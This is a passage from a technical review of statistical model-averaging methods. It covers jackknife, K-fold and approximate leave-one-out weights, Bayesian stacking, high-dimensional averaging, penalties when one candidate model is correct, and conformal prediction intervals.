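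*Jackknife Partially Linear Model Averaging for the Conditional Quantile Prediction* (Lv, 2022) addresses uncertainty about the shape of a relationship. Each candidate model gives one continuous predictor a curved effect, estimated with splines, and treats all other predictors as linear, so eight continuous predictors give eight candidates. The coefficients are smooth functions of the quantile level τ, so one estimation gives every quantile. The leave-one-out criterion integrates the check loss over all τ between 0 and 1. In practice, Lv replaces the integral with an average over n evenly spaced quantiles.

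Lv proves that the weights are optimal for this average loss and reports that they forecast better than the alternatives in simulations and one application. Every candidate model contains all the predictors, so this kind of averaging does little to reduce the number of estimated coefficients.

A penalised criterion is another alternative to cross-validation, besides QRIC. Bao, Cai and colleagues (2023) use one in *Penalized Optimal Forecast Combination for Quantile Regressions*, study its asymptotic optimality, and apply it to excess returns.

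### UK growth and inflation

Phella tested jackknife weights on one-quarter-ahead quantile forecasts of UK output growth and consumer price inflation. The candidates are quantile autoregressions, which predict a quantile from past outcomes. Some also include selected macroeconomic variables or factors from a large panel. Phella chose the weights once, within the estimation sample, and kept them fixed. The quantiles range from 10% to 90% and so exclude the extreme tails.

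Phella measures accuracy by final prediction error and coverage. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall below the forecast, which for a 10% quantile should be about 10%. For growth, jackknife and QRIC weights beat equal weights and weights based on AIC or BIC at most quantiles on both measures. They also beat a regression with all the predictors. For inflation, a quantile autoregression with one lag beat every average.

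The growth result therefore supports choosing weights on held-out data, but it doesn't justify the extra computation, since QRIC did about as well. The comparison with AIC and BIC weights may also be too easy to win, because Phella's formulas omit the sample size that should multiply the logarithm of the loss. If the calculations followed these formulas, each additional coefficient would divide a candidate's AIC weight by about 2.7, almost regardless of how much it improved the fit.

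The inflation result resembles the one for US series, where a simple autoregression was hard to beat at longer horizons. When a small model captures nearly everything predictable, errors in the estimated weights can reduce accuracy by more than averaging improves it.

### A general criterion and a faster way to compute it

Yu and colleagues replace squared error and check loss with a general loss D. If f̃ₘᵢ is candidate m's prediction for subject i without that subject's data, their weights minimise

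C(w) = Σᵢ D(yᵢ, Σₘ wₘf̃ₘᵢ)

Squared error loss gives JMA, or leave-subject-out averaging if each subject has several observations, and check loss gives Lu and Su's method. The 2025 journal paper works out several new cases.

For longitudinal outcomes that are 0 or 1, the loss is −2[y ln f + (1 − y) ln(1 − f)], where f is the forecast probability. For longitudinal counts, such as a patient's number of seizures, it is −2[y ln f − f], where f is the forecast count. In simulated count data with 200 subjects and 128 candidate models, averaging lowered the loss by 3% to 5% compared with selection by QIC. Equal weights had nearly seven times the loss of the cross-validated weights.

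**Spatial data.** House prices in one district depend on prices nearby. Candidate models can differ in their predictors and in which districts they count as neighbours. A forecast for a new unit uses the observed outcomes of its neighbours, so the target depends on the sample. The usual theory assumes that new data are independent of the sample, but the theorem allows this dependence if its effect on the loss is small enough as the sample grows.

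**Quantiles with correlated observations.** Lu and Su assume independent observations, and Yu and colleagues drop that assumption. But the criterion Yu and colleagues use still sums the check loss as if the observations were independent. In samples of ordinary size, leave-one-out is therefore presumably still too optimistic for time series, because the errors of neighbouring observations carry information about the held-out error.

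Outside least squares, the obstacle is again the number of refits. Yu and colleagues therefore developed a second-order-approximated leave-one/subject-out method (SEAL), which starts from the full-sample estimate and corrects it for the absence of each subject. It works for estimates θ̂ that solve a set of equations U(θ) = 0, where U adds up a contribution from every subject:

1. Estimate the candidate once on all the data. At θ̂ the contributions sum to zero.
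2. Remove subject i's contribution uᵢ. The remaining sum is −uᵢ, so θ̂ no longer solves the equations.
3. Let J be the rate at which the remaining sum rises as θ falls. To a first approximation, the new solution is θ̂ − J⁻¹uᵢ.
4. Add a term for the curvature of the equations, and solve the resulting quadratic system with a few quick iterations that start from θ̂.

For least squares the equations are linear, so step 3 is exact and gives the leverage shortcut. For other models it is only approximate. Suppose three of ten patients are ill, and a logistic model with only an intercept estimates the probability of illness as 0.3. Without one of the ill patients, the exact estimate is 2/9, or 0.2222. The first-order correction gives 0.2283, and the second-order correction gives 0.2227.

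The approximation error shrinks at least as fast as q^(3/2)/n² for a model with q parameters, and Yu and colleagues prove that weights based on SEAL are still asymptotically optimal. They timed both versions on the 1,000 random splits of the respiratory trial:

| Training participants | SEAL | Full refitting | Mean loss, SEAL | Mean loss, refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 1,837 seconds | 5,996 seconds | 0.237 | 0.238 |
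| 77 | 2,241 seconds | 15,284 seconds | 0.196 | 0.196 |

SEAL was 3.3 times as fast with the small training sets and 6.8 times as fast with the larger ones, with no loss of accuracy. Its speed advantage should continue to grow with the number of subjects, because more subjects require more refits and each refit takes longer. Yu and colleagues left full refitting out of their larger simulations because it would have taken too long.

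The derivation requires U to have continuous third derivatives. The equations of quantile regression are step functions, so SEAL doesn't directly speed up Lu and Su's method, which would benefit most from a speedup. Yu and colleagues mention quantile regression with a smoothed check loss as a possible application.

### Density forecasts and Bayesian stacking

A density forecast gives the whole probability distribution of the outcome. Bayesian regression produces one naturally. It starts from a prior distribution for the coefficients, updates it with the data, and averages the forecasts over the updated (posterior) distribution. Bayesian stacking combines several such densities. Let p̃ₘᵢ be the density that candidate m, estimated without observation i, assigns to the outcome yᵢ. The weights in the unit simplex maximise the leave-one-out log score:

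(1/n) Σᵢ ln(Σₘ wₘp̃ₘᵢ)

Bayesian stacking has the same structure as JMA, but it uses held-out densities instead of held-out predictions and the log score instead of squared error. Zulj, Jin and Magnusson (2024), in *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators*, credit Yao and colleagues with proposing the log score for this purpose in 2018.

Averaging densities differs from averaging point forecasts. Suppose two candidates forecast normal distributions with variance 1 and means 0 and 2. With equal weights, the combined density has mean 1 but variance 2, because the candidates' means differ. If the outcome is 3, the candidates' log scores are −5.4 and −1.4, and the combination's is −2.1. The log score heavily penalises a density close to zero at the observed outcome, so stacking tends to keep some weight on candidates that cover outcomes to which the others assign almost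 no density.

Stacking can also combine only the posterior means, using squared error to choose the weights. This is JMA with Bayesian predictions. If the prior for the coefficients is normal and centred on zero, the predictions are the same as those of a penalised regression that shrinks the coefficients.

The large-sample theory covers this second version. Le and Clarke showed in 2017 that leave-one-out error consistently estimates the stack's risk, but under the distribution implied by the Bayesian model, not the one that generated the data. Zulj and colleagues prove the usual asymptotic optimality under the true distribution for linear regressions with normal priors. They argue that an existing theorem extends to logistic regression, but one of its conditions, on how fast the posterior means converge, remains unproven for misspecified models of this kind. Their theorems do not cover stacking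 densities by the log score.

Even the linear theorem is sometimes not very informative. It requires every leverage to shrink like 1/n, which keeps the number of coefficients fixed. If the priors are fixed too, their effect vanishes as n grows and all the candidates converge to the same least squares fit, so any weights are asymptotically optimal. The theorem is more informative for Zellner's g prior, which multiplies all the least squares coefficients by g/(g + σ²) at every sample size.

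Zulj and colleagues simulated 100 candidates that differ only in g, with 14 predictors, σ² = 1 and 50 or 100 observations. Over 10,000 repetitions, stacking did at least as well as the single candidate with the best cross-validation score, and its advantage was largest in small, noisy samples. Much of this advantage comes from the choice of candidates. The values of g are equally spaced from 0.01 to 1,000, so the first candidate multiplies the coefficients by 0.01 and the second by 0.91. With 50 observations and a weak signal, the best factor is roughly 0.4 to 0.5. Only stacking can reach it, by mixing the first candidate with another. If the small values of g had been closer together, selection would probably have done nearly as well.

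## More predictors than observations

Most of the methods described so far need more observations than coefficients in every candidate model. Genetic data sets often record thousands of genes for fewer than a hundred samples, and a forecaster with ten years of monthly data can easily collect more than 120 predictor series. One approach summarizes the predictors in a few estimated factors. Another keeps the individual predictors and spreads them over many small candidate models.

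### What breaks

If a regression has as many coefficients as observations, least squares normally fits every outcome exactly. Every leverage is then 1, and the shortcut for the jackknife residual no longer works. MMA also fails, because its variance estimate divides by n minus the number of coefficients, which is zero. With more coefficients than observations, least squares has infinitely many solutions that fit perfectly.

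Forecasts deteriorate well before the number of predictors reaches the number of observations. With normally distributed predictors, estimating k coefficients from n observations adds about σ²k/(n − k − 1) to the expected squared error for a new observation, where σ² is the error variance. For n = 100, this is 1.0σ² with 50 coefficients and 10σ² with 90.

The number of candidate models also becomes unmanageable, because p predictors have 2ᵖ subsets, or about 10¹⁵ for fifty predictors. Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2020) call averaging over so many models infeasible in *Parsimonious Model Averaging With a Diverging Number of Parameters*. They instead rank the predictors with a penalised regression and average the nested models this ranking produces.

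Computing time is another obstacle, because the leverage shortcut is exact only for least squares. With logistic or penalised regressions, leave-one-out weights for 100 candidate models and 1,000 observations require 100,000 separate estimations.

### Ando and Li's grouped regressions

In 2014, Tomohiro Ando and Ker-Chau Li proposed a two-step method for linear regressions. *A Weight-Relaxed Model Averaging Approach for High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (Ando and Li, 2017) extended it to other kinds of outcomes, such as counts.

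The forecaster first regresses the outcome on each predictor separately and sorts the predictors by p-value, which for linear regression is the same as sorting by the size of their correlation with the outcome. The forecaster then cuts the sorted list into M + 1 groups and discards the last, which has the weakest predictors. Each remaining group supplies the predictors for one candidate model.

The second step computes each candidate's leave-one-out predictions f̃ₘᵢ and minimises

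Σᵢ (yᵢ − Σₘ wₘf̃ₘᵢ)², subject only to 0 ≤ wₘ ≤ 1

The weights do not have to sum to one. The criterion is still quadratic without that constraint, and *Enhancing Multi-model Inference with Natural Selection* (2019) gives a matrix form of it that uses the leverage shortcut.

Ando and Li dropped the usual rule that the weights sum to one, because their candidate models contain different predictors and so capture different parts of the signal. Suppose 50 predictors, uncorrelated with each other in a sample of 100 observations, are split into five candidates of ten. Each candidate's predictors contribute 0.2 to the outcome's variance, and σ² = 1, so estimating each candidate's coefficients adds 0.1 to the loss. If the weights must sum to one, the best weight for each candidate is 0.2, which keeps only a fifth of every estimated effect and gives an expected loss of 0.66. Without the rule, the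 best weight for each is 0.667, and the expected loss is 0.33.

The rule raises the loss this much because the groups are disjoint. If the candidates instead contained the first group, the first two groups, and so on up to all five, weights of 0.333 on the smallest and 0.667 on the largest would sum to one and give a loss of 0.37. This agrees with Xu and Zhang's result that relaxing the rule brings little benefit for nested candidates. With thousands of predictors, however, the largest nested candidate has too many coefficients for least squares.

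Free weights also have drawbacks. Zou and colleagues point out that weights summing to one keep a combination of unbiased forecasts unbiased. If inflation averages 2% and every candidate has an intercept, weights that sum to 3.33 produce forecasts averaging 6.7%. The forecaster should therefore subtract the mean from the outcome first. The error of the combined forecast also contains the outcome multiplied by Σₘ wₘ − 1, so if the outcome is correlated over time, the errors generally are too.

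Wan, Fang and Jiang (2025), in *High-Dimensional Model Averaging via Cross-Validation*, object to the grouping because only one candidate model can contain the most important predictors. They add that the screening may discard predictors that matter, especially when many have small effects.

A more serious problem is that the p-values use all the outcomes, including the one held out for each leave-one-out prediction. With 100 observations and 1,000 predictors that are pure noise, the ten predictors with the highest correlations look useful by chance, and a regression on them has a leave-one-out error more than a third below that of the mean. Repeating the screening each time an observation is left out would remove this bias but take much more computation.

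Ando and Li proved that their weights are asymptotically optimal, but the theorem takes the groups as given. For linear regression, the number of predictors per candidate can grow no faster than n^(3/4), and the theorem's other conditions imply that the number of candidates grows more slowly than n^(1/4). In large samples, the candidates together must therefore contain fewer predictors than observations. Screening has to remove the excess predictors, and the theorem does not cover that step.

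### K-fold weights

K-fold cross-validation reduces the computing cost by omitting observations in blocks. The forecaster divides the sample at random into K equal parts, called folds, estimates every candidate K times, each time without one fold, and predicts the omitted fold. If f̃ₘᵢ is now candidate m's prediction from the data without observation i's fold, the weights in the unit simplex minimise

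CV(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − Σₘ wₘf̃ₘᵢ)²

K-fold cross-validation model averaging with K = n is jackknife model averaging (JMA). With K = 5, the 100 candidates above require 500 held-out estimations instead of 100,000. Choosing the weights is still a small quadratic program. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2020) note in *Optimal model averaging for single-index models with divergent dimensions* that the held-out predictions take up nearly all the computation.

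However, each regression uses only n(1 − 1/K) observations, which raises its estimation variance by a factor of about K/(K − 1). This favours small candidates. In the earlier example, where equal weights on the two candidates were best, using five folds raises the small candidate's weight from 0.5 to 0.56 and increases the loss by about 1%. Using two folds raises the weight to 0.67 and increases the loss by 11%.

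The bias is much worse for large candidate models. With 50 observations and 30 coefficients, estimation adds about 1.6σ² to the squared error. Five-fold cross-validation fits the model on only 40 observations, which raises this to 3.3σ². Ten folds fit it on 45 observations and reduce the figure to 2.1σ², but require twice as many estimations. The choice of K therefore matters most when the candidates are large relative to the sample.

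*Model averaging prediction by K-fold cross-validation* (Zhang and Liu, 2023) provides the main theory. If all the candidates are misspecified, the cross-validation weights achieve the lowest possible prediction risk as the sample grows. This risk is the expected squared gap between the combined prediction and the true mean for a new observation, whereas Hansen and Racine's theorem concerns accuracy at the predictor values in the sample. If some candidates are correct, their total weight tends to one. Zhang and Liu report lower risk than other averaging methods in simulations and apply the method to credit card defaults.

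### Penalised candidates

Penalised regression can estimate candidate models that are too large for least squares. The lasso, for example, minimises the average squared error plus λ times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, which shrinks the coefficients and sets many of them to zero. Zou, Wang and colleagues proved that averaging such estimates can still be asymptotically optimal.

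Wan and colleagues used this idea to build a method for many predictors. It first runs a lasso on all the predictors, choosing λ by cross-validation. It then ranks the predictors with non-zero coefficients by the size of those coefficients, followed by the rest in order of their individual p-values. It builds four nested candidates from the top of the ranking and splits the remaining predictors into disjoint groups of ten.

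Suppose the first lasso keeps 18 of 1,000 predictors. Wan and colleagues' recommended rule then gives nested candidates with 10, 20, 30 and 40 predictors and 96 candidates with ten predictors each, so the method discards no predictors. A formula sets each candidate's penalty from the first lasso's λ, which avoids 100 separate searches. Five-fold cross-validation then chooses weights that sum to one, for squared error or another convex loss. The first lasso and the ranking use all the outcomes, so the held-out errors are again too optimistic.

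**Error bounds.** Let s be the largest number of non-zero coefficients that any candidate would have with unlimited data, and define

r = √(s ln(pM)/n)

If all the candidates are misspecified, the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and the best weights is at most of order r/φ², apart from adjustments when the best weights are spread over many candidates. φ² is small when some candidates make nearly the same predictions. Since p and M enter the bound only through a logarithm, both can be much larger than n. But the bound is of little use in small samples. With s = 10, p = 1,000, M = 100 and n = 100, r is 1.07, while two weight vectors can differ by at most 2 by this measure. With n = 10,000, r is 0.11.

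Wan and colleagues also prove that, for squared error, no method can have a guaranteed error much below this bound. The upper and lower bounds differ by roughly a factor of φ.

Their optimality theorem requires r to shrink faster than the loss that the best average would have with unlimited data. Like the √n condition of Yu and colleagues, this rules out candidates that approach the truth quickly. But according to Wan and colleagues, it is the first such theorem to allow more candidates than observations.

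**When a candidate is correct.** Suppose some of the nested candidates contain every relevant predictor, and let s now be the number of relevant predictors. The total weight on wrong candidates is at most of order √(s ln p/n), so the correct ones eventually get all the weight. The excess prediction risk is of order s ln p/n, the same rate as for a single lasso. Any advantage of averaging is therefore a constant factor, which can be measured only by experiment.

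### The fast greedy algorithm

With squared error, the weights solve a standard quadratic program. Other losses need an iterative method. The older greedy algorithm starts from one candidate and, in round N, moves a fraction 2/(N + 2) of the way towards whichever candidate lowers the criterion most. The criterion can rise between rounds, and the algorithm converges slowly.

Wan and colleagues replace this with a faster algorithm:

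1. Put all the weight on the candidate with the lowest cross-validation score. Call this starting point z.
2. Compute the gradient at z, which gives the rate at which the criterion changes as each weight rises. Subtract 1/L times the gradient from z, where L controls the step size.
3. Replace the result with the nearest point in the unit simplex. For example, (0.7, 0.5, −0.1) becomes (0.6, 0.4, 0).
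4. Compare the criterion there with a quadratic upper bound computed at z. If the criterion is higher, increase L and repeat steps 2 and 3 with the shorter step.
5. Set the next z a little beyond the new weights, in the direction of the latest change. This extrapolation speeds up convergence.
6. Return to step 2, and stop when moving weight towards any candidate would no longer lower the criterion noticeably.

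After N rounds, the criterion's distance from its minimum is at most proportional to 1/(N + 1)², compared with 1/(N + 3) for the greedy algorithm. After 99 rounds, these factors are 1/10,000 and 1/102. The theory does not guarantee that the criterion falls in every round, but it did in the application.

### Simulations and gene data

Wan and colleagues simulated linear regressions with 100 or 200 observations and 1,000 or 2,000 predictors. They drew 100 samples for each setting and tested the forecasts on 1,000 new observations. Either only 20 predictors had non-zero coefficients, or the coefficients declined along the list of predictors, exponentially or following a power law. The correlation between two predictors either halved with each step apart in the list, or was 0.5 for neighbours and zero for all other pairs.

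The table shows the average test errors with 100 observations and 2,000 predictors. MCP is a penalty that levels off for large coefficients, so it shrinks them less than the lasso does.

| Coefficients | Correlated predictors | Lasso | MCP | Ando and Li | Averaged lasso | Averaged MCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 non-zero | Gradual decline | 0.368 | 0.425 | 1.171 | 0.329 | 0.279 |
| 20 non-zero | Neighbours only | 0.543 | 0.864 | 1.466 | 0.505 | 0.253 |
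| Power decline | Gradual decline | 0.197 | 0.241 | 0.374 | 0.187 | 0.193 |
| Power decline | Neighbours only | 0.199 | 0.221 | 0.624 | 0.188 | 0.181 |
| Exponential decline | Gradual decline | 0.233 | 0.390 | 1.136 | 0.216 | 0.203 |
| Exponential decline | Neighbours only | 0.275 | 0.316 | 1.754 | 0.243 | 0.199 |

The paper defines these numbers as mean squared errors, but the error variance is 0.25, and no method's mean squared error on new data can be that far below it. The numbers are presumably half the squared error, which makes the unavoidable part 0.125. In the first row, the avoidable error is then 0.243 for the lasso, 0.204 for the averaged lasso and 0.154 for the averaged MCP.

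The averaged lasso had a lower reported error than the plain lasso in all 24 linear settings, by 2% to 12%. Wan and colleagues overstate their results when they describe their methods as uniformly superior. With 1,000 predictors, 200 observations, power decline and gradually declining correlations, the plain lasso had an error of 0.160, slightly lower than the averaged MCP's 0.161.

Ando and Li's method did worst in every row of the table. One likely reason is that correlated predictors fall into different groups. Each regression then picks up part of the effects of predictors in other groups, and adding up the forecasts counts those effects more than once. The comparison does not isolate the effect of dropping the sum-to-one rule, because the two methods also differ in their candidate models and in whether they use a penalty.

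In logistic regressions for outcomes of 0 or 1, averaging usually performed best with 200 observations. With 100 observations and correlation only between neighbouring predictors, a single penalised regression was sometimes better. With exponentially declining coefficients and 2,000 predictors, for example, the mean log loss was 0.291 for a single regression with SCAD, a penalty similar to MCP, and 0.316 for an average of such regressions.

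In a test on real data, Wan and colleagues predicted riboflavin production from 4,088 genes with 71 observations. They trained each method on 50 observations, tested it on the other 21, and repeated this for 100 random splits. All their model averages had lower mean errors than the competing methods. They also argue that averaging must forecast better than selection because it reaches a lower cross-validation score. That does not follow, because the best weights always score at least as well as the best single candidate, so the evidence for averaging comes from the test errors.

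### Approximate leave-one-out weights

When there are many observations and the candidate models are of moderate size, the difficulty is the number of refits, not the number of coefficients. Choosing the weights by K-fold cross-validation requires fewer refits but leaves smaller estimation samples. Chen, Liao and Xu (2026), in *An Efficient Jackknife Model Averaging Method*, instead approximate the leave-one-out criterion for generalized linear models, such as logistic regression. Like SEAL, their method avoids solving a new optimisation problem for each omitted observation.

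They prove that, under certain conditions, the difference between the approximate and exact weights vanishes as the sample grows. The approximate weights are also asymptotically optimal when all the candidates are misspecified. In their experiments, the method was much faster than exact leave-one-out averaging and predicted better than some common selection and averaging methods. It also screens out some candidates, because the approximation reduces the number of refits for each candidate but not the number of candidates.

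## When one candidate model is correct

The optimality theorems for JMA and related methods mostly assume that no candidate model is correct. A candidate is correct if it contains every predictor that affects the outcome, even if it also contains useless ones. Below, "the correct candidate" means the smallest correct model. Candidates that lack a relevant predictor are under-fitted, and those that add useless predictors to the correct candidate are over-fitted.

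### One additional predictor

Take two nested regressions, a small one with k coefficients and a large one with one more predictor, and let the error variances be equal. Let D be the amount by which the additional predictor lowers the sum of squared residuals, and let w be the weight on the small regression. The large regression's residuals are uncorrelated with the difference between the two sets of fitted values, so averaging adds w²D to its sum of squared residuals, SSR. Multiplied by n, the Mallows criterion is therefore

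SSR + w²D + 2σ̂²(k + 1 − w)

which is smallest at w = σ̂²/D. The t-ratio z of the additional predictor, its estimated coefficient divided by its standard error, satisfies D = σ̂²z². The weight on the large regression is therefore

1 − 1/z² if |z| > 1, and 0 otherwise

In the worked example with five observations, D is 10 and σ̂² is 3.33, so z² is 3 and the formula gives an MMA weight of 0.667, the same as in the example. With equal variances, the JMA weight is about the same in large samples.

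If the additional predictor matters, z² grows in proportion to n and the large regression's weight tends to one. If the predictor is useless, z is approximately standard normal at every sample size. The predictor then gets a positive weight whenever z lies outside the range from −1 to 1, which happens in about 32% of samples. Its average weight over all samples is 0.15.

With unequal variances, the low-leverage approximation to the JMA criterion gives the same formula, but z uses a standard error that allows for the unequal variances. A useless predictor therefore still gets a positive JMA weight about 32% of the time. MMA uses the ordinary standard error, which is too small in Hansen and Racine's design with unequal variances because it understates the variance of the coefficient on x₂ by a factor of five. If x₂ were useless in that design, MMA would give it a positive weight in about 65%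 of large samples.

These positive weights raise the MSFE only slightly. Always including a useless predictor adds σ²/n, selecting a model by AIC or leave-one-out cross-validation adds 0.57σ²/n, and averaging adds a third of σ²/n. With 100 observations, averaging therefore raises the MSFE by about 0.3%.

Hansen (2014), in *Model averaging, asymptotic risk, and regressor groups*, pointed out that the two-model average is numerically identical to the James–Stein estimator, a 1961 method that shrinks a group of coefficients towards zero by a common factor. If the large regression adds q predictors, the weight on the small one is qσ̂²/D. James and Stein recommended q − 2 in place of q. In their theory, any constant up to 2(q − 2) gives a lower expected loss than least squares on all the predictors, whatever the true coefficients. The Mallows value, q, is within this limit when q is at least 4.

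Hansen extended the result to longer lists of candidate models. If every candidate adds at least four predictors to the one before it and the variances are equal, then in large samples MMA has a lower expected loss than the largest regression, whatever the coefficients. Hansen therefore advises forecasters to add predictors in groups of four or more. In simulations, grouping gave a substantially lower error than averaging all the nested models.

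### Several over-fitted candidates

Zhang and Liu (2017), in *Inference after Model Averaging in Linear Regression Models*, studied longer lists of nested candidate models with fixed coefficients. They found that, in the limit, MMA and JMA both give zero weight to the under-fitted candidates, while the weights on the correct and over-fitted candidates stay random.

We can calculate how random they are if the variances are equal and each over-fitted candidate adds one useless predictor. Let zⱼ be the t-ratio of the j-th useless predictor when it enters. In large samples, the total weight on the over-fitted candidates is the largest of the values

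1 − j/(z₁² + … + zⱼ²)

or zero if none is positive. If z₁² = 0.5 and z₂² = 4, for example, the values are −1 and 0.56, so the over-fitted candidates get 0.56. The correct candidate gets all the weight in 68% of samples if there is one useless predictor, in 55% if there are two, and in only 35% if there are six. A long tail of useless predictors therefore makes it unlikely that the weights identify the correct candidate.

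Two theorems for other loss functions show only that the total weight on under-fitted candidates tends to zero. Yu and colleagues prove that the total weight on correct candidates tends to one, and conclude that their method can identify all the exactly correct models. *Model Averaging under Flexible Loss Functions* has a similar theorem and compares it with consistency in model selection, the property that makes BIC choose the right model in large samples. But both papers count over-fitted candidates as correct, so their theorems allow weight to remain on those candidates. AIC also excludes under-fitted models in large samples, but it is not consistent.

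The random weights can also make the averaged coefficients non-normal. When there is one useless predictor, its averaged coefficient is exactly zero in 68% of samples and z − 1/z standard errors in the rest, so its distribution has a spike at zero and two tails. If the useless predictor is correlated with a useful one, the useful predictor's averaged coefficient is also non-normal, because it is a randomly weighted average of two different estimates.

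### Why the optimality ratio does not tend to one

*On Asymptotic Optimality of Least Squares Model Averaging* shows that MMA is not asymptotically optimal if the correct candidate and the over-fitted ones all have a fixed number of coefficients. Even a method whose weight on the correct candidate tends to one can fail to be asymptotically optimal.

The benchmark, the average with the lowest loss in the actual sample, can correct estimation errors. Suppose the correct candidate has two uncorrelated predictors, and an under-fitted one has only the first. In half of samples, the estimated effect of the second predictor is too far from zero. Someone who knew the truth could then shrink the estimate to exactly the right value by putting a small weight on the under-fitted candidate. In those samples, the best average has about half the expected loss of the correct candidate. In the other half,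 the estimate is too close to zero, and weights that are nonnegative and sum to one cannot enlarge it.

The weight needed for this correction shrinks like 1/√n, so a fixed grid of weights is eventually too coarse to include it. The correct candidate is then the best choice on the grid in large samples. A 2023 proof by Fang and colleagues used a similar restriction, which is why it reached the opposite conclusion. The correct candidate is also the best choice in the limit if the weights must minimise expected loss rather than the loss in one sample, because nobody can know in advance whether the estimate will be too large.

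The paper's simulations with five relevant and six useless predictors are consistent with this. Even with 50,000 observations, the average loss of MMA is more than twice that of the best weighted average in the same sample. Its expected loss is reported as only about 8% above the minimum, but that figure comes from putting the estimated weights into a formula for fixed weights. The formula ignores that a useless predictor gets weight precisely when its estimated effect is large. With two relevant predictors and one useless one, the formula puts the expected loss 4.5% above the minimum on average, while the true excess is 16.7%.

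### A heavier penalty

One remedy is to replace the 2 in the Mallows penalty with a factor φ that grows with the sample size. Zhang and colleagues use φ = ln(n) in their parsimonious model averaging, so that the criterion equals BIC when one candidate has all the weight. With two models, the weight on the large regression becomes 1 − φ/(2z²), or zero if that is negative. A useless predictor then gets a positive weight in 13% of samples when n is 100, 3% when n is 10,000 and 0.9% when n is a million.

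As the sample grows, the weight on the correct candidate tends to one, and the averaged coefficients have the same limiting normal distribution as if the forecaster had known the correct model. The second result requires the correct model to have far fewer than n^(1/4)/√φ coefficients, which is about 2, up to a constant, with 1,000 observations. The theory also assumes equal variances.

The heavier penalty does worse when effects are real but small. The table gives the expected loss from one additional predictor, in units of σ²/n, for normal errors with known variance.

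| True effect, in standard errors | Always omit | Always include | Mallows penalty (φ = 2) | φ = ln(n), n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 1.45 | 2.01 |
| 4 | 16 | 1 | 1.24 | 1.75 |

The heavier penalty saves 0.22 when the predictor is useless and loses about 0.5 when it has a moderate effect. Its largest possible loss grows with ln(n), while the Mallows penalty's stays bounded. If no candidate is correct, many predictors usually have moderate effects, and the losses add up.

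The normal approximation is unreliable for the same effects. If the true effect is two standard errors from zero, the heavier penalty sets the averaged coefficient to exactly zero in 31% of samples of 100 observations. The approximation is accurate only once the sample is large enough that every real effect is many standard errors from zero.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that their weights are asymptotically optimal if all the candidates are wrong, but under a stricter condition than is required for the Mallows penalty. The number of distinct predictors in the candidates, multiplied by φ, must be negligible relative to n times the expected loss of the best average. As in the theorem for vector autoregressions, this condition makes the penalty irrelevant in the limit, and the list of candidates must stop even further short of the best size. The theorem is therefore no evidence that the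 heavier penalty is harmless with a longer list.

In simulations with a correct candidate, MMA did best for most signal strengths at 100 observations, and parsimonious averaging did best for most at 400 or 600. With more predictors than observations, parsimonious averaging had 17% to 28% less error than MMA at 100 observations and 50% to 59% less at 200. It used 10 to 18 predictors, compared with 22 to 59 for MMA. A single regression with the SCAD penalty did better than parsimonious averaging in three of the eight settings, all with little noise.

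Parsimonious averaging usually beat MMA even when every candidate was wrong. This seems to contradict the table, but the candidates were wrong only because two predictors had nonlinear effects. The other predictors had either a large linear effect or none, which suits a heavy penalty. Predictors whose importance declines slowly would have been a harder test.

Zhang and colleagues used parsimonious averaging and MMA on real data from 120 rats to predict the activity of one gene from 100 to 500 others. Over 300 random splits, the two methods had nearly the same median squared error, between 0.0036 and 0.0043. Parsimonious averaging typically used 9 to 13 genes, and MMA used 19 to 24. The heavier penalty in parsimonious averaging made the model easier to interpret but did not improve the forecasts.

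A forecaster who doesn't know whether a candidate is correct could use the data to choose the penalty φ. According to *On Asymptotic Optimality of Least Squares Model Averaging*, Fang and colleagues proposed in 2022 to select φ between 2 and ln(n) by cross-validation. A simple version would hold out one part of the sample, compute the weights under each penalty from the rest, predict the held-out part, and keep the penalty with the lower error.

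Cross-validating the penalty probably helps when the two penalties lead to very different forecasts. With one useless predictor, though, their expected losses differ by only about 0.2σ²/n, and the noise in the difference between their cross-validation scores is of the same order, so more data would not make the choice reliable. Zhang and colleagues also cite a 2005 result by Yang that no method can both identify the correct model consistently and achieve the best possible risk, a limit that also applies to cross-validating the penalty.

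### Confidence intervals and prediction intervals

A confidence interval is for a fixed quantity such as a coefficient. If the weights are fixed in advance, the usual normal intervals are a reasonable starting point, since *Distribution Theory of the Least Squares Averaging Estimator* (Liu, 2013) shows that the averaged coefficients are then asymptotically normal. If the weights are estimated, distortions such as the spike at zero make normal intervals unreliable.

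Zhang and Liu instead simulate the non-normal distribution. They draw the underlying normal variables many times, compute the weights and the averaged coefficient for each draw, and take the ends of the interval from the results. In their experiments, these intervals reached the intended coverage, the share of samples in which the interval contains the true value. *Post-averaging inference for optimal model averaging estimator in generalized linear models* (Yu, Lian and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to models such as logistic regression.

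Forecasters usually want a prediction interval, which should contain the next outcome with, say, 95% probability. Qu, Wang and Zhang build one for averaged forecasts in *Prediction Intervals for Model Averaging*, using conformal inference, a method that compares a possible outcome with the errors in the existing data. To forecast at new predictor values, the forecaster

1. guesses a value y for the new outcome and adds it to the sample;
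2. estimates all the candidates and the weights on the n + 1 observations;
3. computes the n + 1 absolute residuals of the averaged fit;
4. keeps y if the share of these residuals that are at least as large as the new one exceeds 5%;
5. repeats this for a grid of values of y, and takes the values that remain as the interval.

With 19 observations, for example, the forecaster rejects y only if its residual is the largest of the 20. If the order of the observations carries no information, the true outcome's residual has a one-in-twenty chance of being the largest. The interval therefore contains the true outcome at least 95% of the time at any sample size n, and its coverage exceeds 95% by at most 1/(n + 1) if the residuals are continuous. The argument holds even if every candidate is wrong and the weights are poor, because the method treats the new observation the same way as the others. Good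 coverage is therefore not evidence that the weights are good, although bad weights do make the intervals longer.

For stationary time series, the guarantee holds only in large samples. Qu, Wang and Zhang report coverage close to the intended level with 150 independent observations and 16 candidate models. Coverage was also close to that level in a simulated stock-return series of 100 periods, and it improved with 200. The intervals also had adequate coverage for 414 house prices in Taipei and for the equity premium. A version that computes the weights only once, on part of the sample, requires less computation but gave slightly longer intervals.

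The basic intervals have nearly the same width for all predictor values. In the earlier example, where growth has a standard deviation of 1 in calm years and 3 in turbulent ones, a constant 90% interval covers almost every calm year but only 80% of turbulent years. An adaptive version, which divides each residual by an estimate of its standard deviation, produced noticeably wider intervals when the model for the standard deviation had many predictors.

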